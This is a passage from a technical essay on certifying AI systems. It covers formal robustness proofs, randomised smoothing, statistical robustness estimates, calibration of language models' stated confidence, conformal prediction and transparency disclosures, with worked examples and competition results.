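Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers need a figure for software reliability to judge whether they have reduced the whole system's risk as far as is reasonably practicable. He argues that they can obtain one in at least some cases, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to make a system safer. Littlewood and Strigini likewise consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when the rest of the system has them.

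The two sides are less far apart than they seem, because Ladkin objects to undemonstrated claims, while a requirement only states what a system should achieve. A certificate can print the requirement next to the much weaker figure that the tests support. For the neural network with the simple radar backup, the entries might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | At most 1 failure per million demands |
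| Shown by testing | The network alone fails less than once in 10,000 demands (95% confidence; 30,000 demands, no failures) |
| Argued, not tested | 99% confidence that the backup program has no faults, based on a mathematical proof |
| Assumptions | The radar works, and the test demands resemble those in use |
| Not shown | The failure rate of the complete system |

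## What does a robustness guarantee cover?

The radar backup in the last example was simple enough for engineers to prove it free of faults. They can also prove narrower claims about neural networks, for example that small changes to an image will not alter the answer. Like any robustness guarantee, such a proof covers only its perturbation set, the exact set of changes that the provider or tester has written down.

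### The perturbation set

For images, the most common set limits how much each pixel can change. A computer stores an image as a list of brightness values. A classifier is robust at an image *x*₀ with limit ε if it gives the same answer for every image whose values each differ from those of *x*₀ by at most ε. Brightness usually has 256 levels, so researchers write ε as a fraction such as 2/255, which means a change of two levels.

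Even a tiny limit allows an enormous number of images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, possible versions. A person would see no difference between them, but there are far too many to test individually.

Readers can tell little from the name of a disturbance about the size of the set a guarantee covers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. One test problem concerns indoor robots whose cameras shift by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by about 0.00025 degrees. A deployer who read "proved robust to camera movement" would probably expect the proof to cover much larger movements, such as those caused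 by bumping into a door frame.

The set of inputs that a guarantee covers can also be too large. Suppose a scratch detector correctly calls a metal part clean in a picture, and is proven to give the same answer when each pixel changes by up to 5%. If a faint scratch then darkens a few pixels by 3%, the proof guarantees that the detector will miss it. A tester therefore has to check that the correct answer stays the same throughout the set.

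### Proving a property of a small network

The prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice on turning. One required property is that the network must not report that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a range of situations, whereas a proof about an image network usually covers only images close to one particular image.

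A neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs it if positive, or zero otherwise. Once a solver has determined which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, computes max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and adds the two. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron can reach 1, so a solver that bounds them separately can only prove that the output is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs zero and the sum is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the sum is −*x*, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover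 every input, so this proves the property without testing individual inputs.

With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) such combinations, so a solver has to avoid most of the splits. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper by Guy Katz and colleagues, showed how to do this for the ACAS Xu networks by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent at first, corrects them as it goes, and splits only when it has to.

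The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three of the thirteen tools decided all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes each. The properties held in 139 checks and failed in 47. A proof does not show that the advice is good, because a network could satisfy the property about approaching aircraft and still advise the pilot to turn the wrong way.

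### How far proofs scale

Levy and Perl write that formal proof becomes infeasible for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The competition shows that this is no longer true in general. These are the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
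| CIFAR-100, small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters (the values a network learns in training) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check, because difficulty also depends on the size of the perturbation set, the type of network and how its developers trained it. The organisers allowed an average of 20 minutes for each VGG16 check, even though some of those checks covered changes to only a single pixel. The limit was 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 networks and the transformers, and the people who set those problems had removed many of the easy cases.

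The transformer results matter most for current AI because language models are also transformers. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than these networks.

A proof about one image does not cover the next image the system receives. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a solver has proved that no change in the set alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks whose developers trained them to be provably robust:

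| Test images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

In the first row, the solver ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, so the true share of robust and correct answers lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. With 10,000 test images, sampling error adds a little under one percentage point on each side. Making a network more robust can also lower its accuracy on undisturbed images. In the table, the network trained for the larger disturbance gets only 57% of them right, compared with 84% for the other.

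### Errors in the proof tools

Solvers can have bugs. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, far more than the winner did, but the organisers penalised it ten times on other problems. The transformer results don't show whether ACT's proofs are right, because the people who set those problems had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples.

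The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. A certifier may soon have to judge proofs from software that no person wrote line by line.

A counterexample is much easier to check than a claim that none exists, because anyone with the network can run it on that input and look at the output. To check the claim, a certifier can run a second solver with independent code. The competition's organisers want solvers to eventually produce a proof that a simpler program can verify.

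Rounding is another problem, because many solvers treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round at every step. A result very close to the limit may therefore differ on another chip or with other software. A certificate should name the exact network file and the software and hardware it runs on.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter took a different approach in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works for large ones. It replaces the network's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the image:

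1. The tester chooses a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random change to each brightness value on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The network classifies a small number of noisy copies, and the tester notes the most common answer.
3. The network classifies *n* fresh noisy copies, and the tester counts how many get that answer.
4. From this count, the tester calculates *p*, a lower confidence bound on the probability of that answer.
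5. If *p* is above one half, the tester certifies the radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise the method gives no guarantee for this image.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The formula works because the noise distribution around a changed image largely overlaps the one around the original. If the image moves by a distance *r*, the probability of the top answer can fall from *p* to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). As long as *r* is smaller than *R*, this stays above one half, and the top answer still wins the vote.

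Suppose σ is 0.25, the confidence level is 99.9%, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. By the zero-failure rule, *p* is 0.001^(1/1,000), or 99.31%. That corresponds to 2.46 standard deviations, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, *p* rises to 99.993% and the radius to about 0.95. This takes a hundred times as much computing but increases the radius by only about half. Doubling the radius from 0.62 would take more than 16 million copies. If 1% of the 100,000 copies get another answer, the radius falls to about 0.57.

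The radius measures total distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.62 covers changing one value by 0.62 or all of them by 0.011, which is just under three brightness levels. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius covers changing all of them by less than half a level. A deployer needs this translation because most people can't interpret "0.62" on its own.

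More noise increases the radius for the same level of agreement, but also makes the image harder to recognise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that allows other noise distributions.

The certificate should include two conditions. First, the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies and not to the original network, so a provider that ships the network without the vote is selling a different system from the certified one. Second, each radius has up to a 0.1% chance of being too large, which could mean ten wrong radii among 10,000 images.

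### Estimating failures under random disturbance

Proof and smoothing both concern the worst change in a set. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) instead estimate how often a random change causes a failure. They compare this with certifying jet engines, which sometimes fail, but at a known rate.

The tool makes, for example, 1,000 randomly disturbed copies of an image and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores. The robustness score is the share of the distribution that lies below a limit, such as 0.60. In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The limit was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gave a robustness score of 95.91%.

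That score looks much better than the network's behaviour. The network gives a wrong answer whenever that answer has more than 50% of the confidence. The wrong answer's confidence averaged 0.499, so the network misclassified about half the disturbed copies. However, the method counts a wrong answer as a failure only if its confidence reaches the limit. Levy and Katz justify this by saying that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. The score is meaningful only if the deployed system gives that warning at the same limit.

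The method also depends on the scores following a normal distribution. In the experiments, they did for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images. For the others, the tool rescales the scores with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and tests them again. If they still do not fit, it gives no result. The tool produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another, so the published averages leave out the images on which it failed.

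Passing the normality test is weak evidence about rare failures. A sample of 1,000 copies shows the shape of the distribution out to about three standard deviations, but a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations out, where the sample has no data. The fit also can never be exact, because confidence scores cannot exceed 100% and a normal distribution has no upper limit.

For less rare failures, the tool gives useful comparisons between types of picture. Random disturbance led to a confident mistake for 2.9% of disturbed cat pictures and 0.6% of disturbed truck pictures. A certifier could use such results to set a stricter requirement for stop signs than for parking signs.

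A later version, gRoMA, extends the estimate from single images to a whole category. It draws images at random, runs RoMA on those the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this result may be from the true average. At 99% confidence, about 23,000 images are enough to rule out an overestimate of more than one percentage point. This margin accounts for the random choice of images but not for errors in the individual scores. The average also leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any disturbance, so the ordinary error rate has to be stated separately.

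### The braking example

Levy and Perl want to build certification on these tools. A public authority would fix the maximum acceptable probability of failure and the perturbation set. A tool would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound was no higher than the authority's limit. Anyone could repeat the test with the same limit and perturbation set to confirm or refute the certificate.

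They illustrate the idea with a camera system that brakes for pedestrians, and apply aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. The authority divides this limit between glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. If glare affected 5% of driving hours, scratches 1% and noise all of them, it could allow 6 failures per billion hours with glare, 20 per billion hours with scratches and 0.5 per billion hours with noise. The total would be 0.05 × 6 + 0.01 × 20 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 failure per billion hours.

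Levy and Perl report no measured run in the example and name no network, test set or result. They say that full validation would require a real deployed system. Yet they write in their conclusion that the framework, applied to a braking system, "produces a concrete, auditable certificate".

The tools could not support such a certificate at this limit. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to reach a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. At a million samples per second, that would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl say developers can use the formula to calculate the sample size in advance, and they warn that the formula is very conservative, but they do not give the number. Simple counting would need only 4.6 billion samples without a failure, though collecting that many realistic images is also infeasible.

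More samples would not remove errors in the tool itself. The best evidence for RoMA's accuracy is a comparison with exact calculations on the ACAS Xu networks, where its estimates differed from the true values by less than 1%. That is good for a method that took under 16 minutes instead of hours, but a 1% error is ten million times larger than one in a billion. Natan Levy also helped develop RoMA, and all the paper's evidence for its accuracy comes from its developers.

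The units also differ, because the limit applies to an hour of driving and the tool estimates failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a single wrong image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about one in 100 trillion.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that their guarantee breaks down when the scores are not normally distributed, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They propose narrowing the perturbation set until the scores fit a normal distribution, and stating which disturbances remain uncertified. This is honest, but the certificate's coverage then depends on the tool's limits. If the scores fit for weak glare but not for low sun, the certificate will leave out the condition in which drivers most need help.

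The proposal is stronger without the aviation limit. An authority could require a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 under specified glare. A tester could check this by counting failures on a few thousand disturbed images, without assuming a normal distribution. RoMA would be worth using mainly when each test is expensive and a rough estimate is enough.

### Accidents and attacks

An attacker can defeat a system that almost never fails under random disturbance. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 values by either +1 or −1, adds them up and decides by the total. Each value may change by at most ε. An attacker who knows the signs can push every value in the harmful direction and shift the total by 3,072ε. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the shift they cause in the total has a standard deviation of only 32ε. If a shift of 1,000ε changes the answer, the attacker succeeds,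 but a random disturbance would have to shift the total by 31 standard deviations, so testers could try random disturbances for years without seeing a failure.

Testers therefore also search for harmful changes deliberately. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most weakens the right answer, while keeping it inside the perturbation set. A successful search proves that the system is not robust at that image, but a failed search gives no upper bound on the failure rate. The zero-failure rule does not apply even after a thousand failed attacks, because they are not a random sample of the attacks that people might try.

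A search can miss many counterexamples. For one set of problems in the competition, the designers built networks with counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. The simplest tool that attempted these problems relies on projected gradient descent to find counterexamples. It found none in 60 checks, while the winning tool found 45.

| Evidence | What it supports | Does it cover an attacker who stays inside the set? |
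|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No change in the set alters the answer | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | No change within the radius alters the vote, at a stated confidence | Yes |
| Random disturbances | A failure rate for disturbances of that kind | No |
| Failed attack | This attack, with this much computing, found nothing | No |

Real attackers can also make changes outside the set. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, changes a few hundred pixels by much more than a limit of 2/255 per pixel allows.

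*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the AI Act's robustness rule (Article 15(4)) covers only accidental errors, while its cybersecurity rule (Article 15(5)) covers attacks. Researchers use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to manipulated inputs, which falls mostly under the cybersecurity rule. A RoMA score could therefore support a claim under the robustness rule but not under the cybersecurity rule. If a certificate describes a system only as "robust", the deployer cannot tell whether the testers examined accidental errors or attacks.

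### Text and language models

Changes to text are harder to describe than changes to brightness. One set of competition problems uses small networks that sort sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers produced rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around these points. The task was to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere inside the box. The winning tool proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, or mistakes by the language model that produces the numbers. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces.

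In 2025, Levy, Ashrov and Katz applied RoMA to language models. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates under random typing errors were 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. However, the scores often failed the normality test, even after rescaling, so the method could not offer a formal guarantee. They usually passed when the researchers replaced words with others of similar meaning, but that does not help a deployer whose users make typing errors.

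The researchers knew the true values because they had tried every possible change. Testing every change is sometimes the best guarantee available. A sentence of 100 letters has only 2,500 versions in which one letter is replaced by another. A tester can run them all, and the result holds for deliberate changes as well as typing errors. With two letters replaced there are about 3 million versions, and with ten there are far more than any computer could test.

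All these results concern narrow changes to a given text. For generative models more broadly, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) conclude in *Controllable AI* that the ability to guarantee behaviour is still limited.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods and requires testers to specify the expected behaviour in detail before they start. Part 3 covers statistical methods. The draft from ISO (2025) requires the organisation to document the intended domain and the disturbances that the system should withstand, and to state whether these disturbances occur inside or outside the domain. For software that recognises the German spoken in Germany, background noise would be inside the domain and Austrian German outside it.

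The organisation must set and justify its thresholds before the assessment. Testers must examine disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as rain at night. The draft recommends, but does not require, a further check if the network moves to hardware with different arithmetic. For attacks, the draft suggests fixing the maximum change to the input and measuring the share of wrong answers under methods such as projected gradient descent. The result applies only to the attack used, and a stronger one could produce more errors.

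Like the AI Act, the draft contains no numerical thresholds. A more serious weakness is that it counts a system as robust if the measured drop in performance is below a threshold, with no allowance for chance.

Suppose the threshold is a drop of five percentage points, and the scratch detector is right on 94 of 100 pictures without glare and on 90 of the same 100 with glare. The measured drop is four points, so the detector passes. But if six pictures went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the drop is about 8.6 points, so the true drop could exceed the threshold. An independent body can guard against this by requiring the upper end, rather than the measured drop, to be below the threshold.

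## How can a system state how sure it is of a single answer?

An accuracy figure describes a system over many cases. A recruiter whose hiring software is right 92% of the time knows that about 8 in 100 of its answers are wrong, but not which ones. Schweighofer and colleagues certify this kind of average. To show how sure it is about a single job application, the software can attach a confidence score to its answer, give a list of possible answers, or decline to answer. A certifier can test all of these methods, but only by checking their results over many applications.

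### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its scores are still useless for finding the wrong answers, because every answer has the same score.

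Suppose two versions of the hiring software are each right on 920 of 1,000 applications. Version A gives every answer a confidence of 92%. Version B gives 99% to 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 64% to the other 200, of which 128 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but recruiters using version B can find 72 of the 80 mistakes by rechecking the 200 doubtful answers, while those using version A would have to recheck about 900 answers to find as many.

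| Measure | What it measures | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, within bands of similar confidence | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half | 0.50 | 0.88 |

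The Brier score, where lower is better, distinguishes the two versions, but the calibration error does not. AUROC measures only the ranking of the answers, so version B would still get 0.88 if it stated confidences of 100% and 95% instead of 99% and 64%. A certificate therefore needs the calibration error and at least one of the other two measures.

The calibration error also depends on how the tester chooses the bands, and bands with few answers make it too high. In a band of 100 answers, a perfectly calibrated system with 90% confidence will show a gap between confidence and accuracy of about 2.4 percentage points on average, just by chance. A tester can show this by reporting the number of answers, the average confidence and the accuracy for each band, with a confidence interval for the accuracy.

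### What language models report about themselves

A language model computes a probability for each word it produces, and it can also write a figure such as "80% sure" in its answer. The two can differ, so a certificate has to state which one the testers checked. Most users see only the written figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

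*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the companies, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their stated confidence was 34% and their accuracy was about 10%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 81% and their accuracy was 92%.

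ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Five had a worse Brier score than someone who guesses among the four options and always reports 25% confidence. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, well below the guesser's 0.1875.

Newer models can be much better calibrated on a narrow task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, found that models available in June 2026 were overconfident by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few weeks later, was almost exactly calibrated. But results for the same model on other tasks show how little this says about its confidence in general:

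| Task for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling AI portraits from photographs | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Reading values from charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Resolving open conjectures in geometry | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The chart result comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). In the same quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 98% confidence and was right 84% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 reported 89% and was right 97% of the time, so a user who trusted the more confident model would have chosen the less accurate one.

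The conjectures come from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which used the Ultra version of the model. The model resolved 9 of the 87 conjectures, although the probabilities it gave implied about 54. The gap is partly due to the researchers having the model choose problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimates. Its ranking was still useful, as it resolved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or higher (24%), but only 5 of the other 70 (7%).

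*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar dependence on the task. Among models that check texts for made-up claims, calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. On one type of error, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 55% and 95%. A calibration claim therefore needs to specify the operating domain it applies to, as an accuracy claim does.

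A provider can correct overconfidence by replacing the model's confidence figures with measured success rates from that domain, but this requires enough cases at each level of confidence. Khaitan and colleagues had only eight problems rated between 80% and 89%, and the model resolved three of them. The corrected figure would be 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 76%.

### Split conformal prediction

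Instead of one answer with a score, a system can give a set of answers that contains the right one in a guaranteed share of cases. The most common method, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. For a program that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, the steps could be:

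1. The tester holds out *n* photographs with known diagnoses, which the developers did not use for training, and chooses α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right diagnosis.
2. For each photograph, the tester calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gives to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
3. The tester sorts the scores and takes the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. For *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.1, this is 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the tester uses the 901st score.
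4. For a new photograph, the program outputs every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 901st score is 0.85. The program then outputs the set of all diagnoses to which it gives a probability of at least 15%. If it gives 70% to a harmless mole, 20% to melanoma and 10% to a wart, the set contains the mole and the melanoma. If it gives 97% to the mole, the set contains only the mole.

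The set contains the right diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the proof, which needs only a ranking argument. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The score is at or below the threshold in 901 of those places, or 90.01%.

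The argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one source meet this condition. It fails if the program is later used on different kinds of patients or with different kinds of cameras.

The guarantee holds even for a useless model, which produces larger sets. With ten possible diagnoses and random scores, the sets would contain nine diagnoses on average. The certificate should therefore state how large the sets are. Coverage also gives no assurance about a model's explanations, as Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*.

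Conformal prediction also works when the system predicts a number. The score can be the distance between the predicted and true values, and the output is then a range around the prediction. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses it in radiotherapy planning.

### The coverage of one particular system

The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples that the tester might have drawn. A certificate applies to one system with one threshold, and that system's real coverage depends on which sample was drawn. If the scores have no ties, the real coverage follows a beta distribution, here with parameters 901 and 100. About 95% of calibration samples then give a real coverage between about 88% and 92%, and almost half give one below 90%.

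A certifier can make it less likely that a system's real coverage falls below 90% by choosing a higher threshold. Using the 916th score instead of the 901st gives about a 95% chance that real coverage is at least 90%, but makes the sets somewhat larger. This is a better basis for a certificate because it applies to the one system a deployer buys rather than to the average of many systems.

Checking the coverage on fresh cases adds more sampling error. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the distribution of the measured coverage with both sources of error included. With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 fresh test cases, the measured coverage will be between about 87.4% and 92.6% in 95% of audits.

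Suppose the auditor measures 88% coverage. That is within the tolerance, so it gives no reason to think the provider applied the method wrongly. But the confidence interval for this system's coverage runs from about 86% to 90%, so the system probably falls short of 90%. The certificate has to make clear whether it certifies that the provider applied the method correctly or that the system reaches 90%.

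### Coverage for each group

Overall coverage can hide poor coverage for some users. If the sets contain the right answer in 95% of cases for 80% of users, and in 70% of cases for the rest, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The smaller group gets a wrong set 30% of the time, three times the certified rate of 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which the sets are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%.

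The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The tester sorts the scores within each group and calculates a threshold for each. The system then applies the threshold for the new case's group. The guarantee then holds for every group. The group with less accurate predictions will usually get larger sets, which are less useful but no longer misleading.

This needs much more data, because every group needs its own calibration sample:

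| Calibration cases in the group | Typical range of real coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |
| 50 | 81% to 97% |
| 8 or fewer | No threshold exists, so the system must output every answer |

The 120 groups in the earlier melanoma example would need 120,000 cases, at 1,000 each. Even that would not guarantee 90% coverage for each patient. Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee this in general, so a certificate has to list the groups for which its coverage holds.

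In medicine, the most important way to group cases can be by diagnosis. A program could leave melanoma out of every set and still have 99.8% coverage, just as the earlier program that always answered "no melanoma" was 99.8% accurate. To prevent this, the tester can calculate a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using only cases that have it. The program then includes melanoma whenever melanoma's score is no higher than the melanoma threshold. Using 1,000 calibration cases for that threshold requires 1,000 people with melanoma.

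### Declining to answer

A system can also pass difficult cases to a person. If version B of the hiring software answers only when its confidence is 99%, it makes 8 mistakes in 800 answers, an error rate of 1% instead of 8%, and leaves the other 200 of the 1,000 applications to the recruiters. A provider could lower the error rate further by leaving more cases unanswered, so a certificate must give both the error rate on the answered cases and the share left unanswered. It should give both figures for each important group, because software that leaves most scanned applications unanswered may be of little use to an employer who receives many of them.

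Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most tests of language models reward guessing over declining to answer, which reinforces overconfidence in training. Their benchmark subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. In the current results (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%).

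The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. This rate can make a weak model look reliable. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. If a model with that rate answered 5% of questions correctly, it would answer 7.6% wrongly and decline the rest, so 60% of the answers it gave would be wrong. By contrast, if the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate would be about 57%, but only about 13% of its answers would be wrong.

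Providers can combine declining with conformal prediction by having the program answer only when the set contains a single diagnosis. The 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose the program produces 600 sets with one diagnosis and 400 larger ones, and 900 of the 1,000 contain the right diagnosis. If all 400 larger sets contain it, the 100 misses are among the single answers, and only 500 of those 600 (83%) are right. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this problem. A certifier can also test the error rate on the answered cases as it would any other performance claim. For version B, 8 mistakes in 800 answers are enough to show an error rate below 2% at the 5% significance level.

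## What can be guaranteed about transparency?

A recruiter may know how often hiring software is right and its confidence score for each answer, but not what data it was trained on or why it rejected a particular applicant. Providers who claim transparency may mean that they have disclosed the facts a deployer needs, that the reasons the software displays are the actual reasons for its decisions, or that a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Testers can check disclosure with a checklist and a user study. Checking whether the displayed reasons or written reasoning are accurate is harder, because it requires evidence about what happens inside the model.

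### Are the required facts there?

Testers first need a list of the facts to look for. The AI Act gives a short one for the instructions for use. A much longer one is in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the standard numbered ISO/IEC 12792, which sorts information into four levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects |
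| System | Intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, validation |
| Model | Type of technology, features taken from the input, data used |
| Dataset | Provenance, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance |

ISO/IEC 12792 provides a common vocabulary, but a certifier still has to decide which items a particular system must disclose. It became a European standard in November 2025, but its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no EU law linked to it, so following it does not appear to bring a presumption of conformity.

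Developers could use a common vocabulary in their documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards, which are structured summaries of a model's uses, performance and limits. It found 947 different section names, with information about usage alone appearing under 97 of them. An auditor who searched only for "limitations" could easily miss limits described under another heading.

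The facts are often missing altogether. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored large AI developers on 100 items and found an average of 40 points. The 2024 average was 58, but the two are not directly comparable, because the researchers had added items, made others stricter and included new companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Developers were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens after release. For model cards, *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large survey in which the sections on evaluation and limitations, probably the ones a deployer needs most, were often missing or incomplete.

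Checks of this kind are easy to repeat. One item in the index requires the developer to name its web crawler and explain how website owners can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google the point for doing both. A second auditor with the same requirement and evidence would probably agree.

A total score, however, doesn't show which items a provider failed to disclose. Mamirov and colleagues give safety evaluation 25% of the weight in their scoring system, so a provider that disclosed everything except safety evaluation would score 75%. A list of the missing items would be more useful to a deployer than that score.

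### Are the facts correct, and do users understand them?

Google received its point for disclosure, which does not show that the crawlers respect the opt-out. To find out whether a statement is true, testers have to compare it with other evidence, such as training logs, contracts with data suppliers or the results of a new test. If there are too many statements to check them all, testers can check a random sample. If they find no errors in a sample of 59, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the statements are wrong. But one false statement about a precluded use can do more harm than 20 about hardware, so testers should check every statement that affects safety.

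Testers also cannot discover what the provider left out by checking a sample of statements. To find undisclosed limits, they can compare the instructions with the provider's internal test reports and customer complaints.

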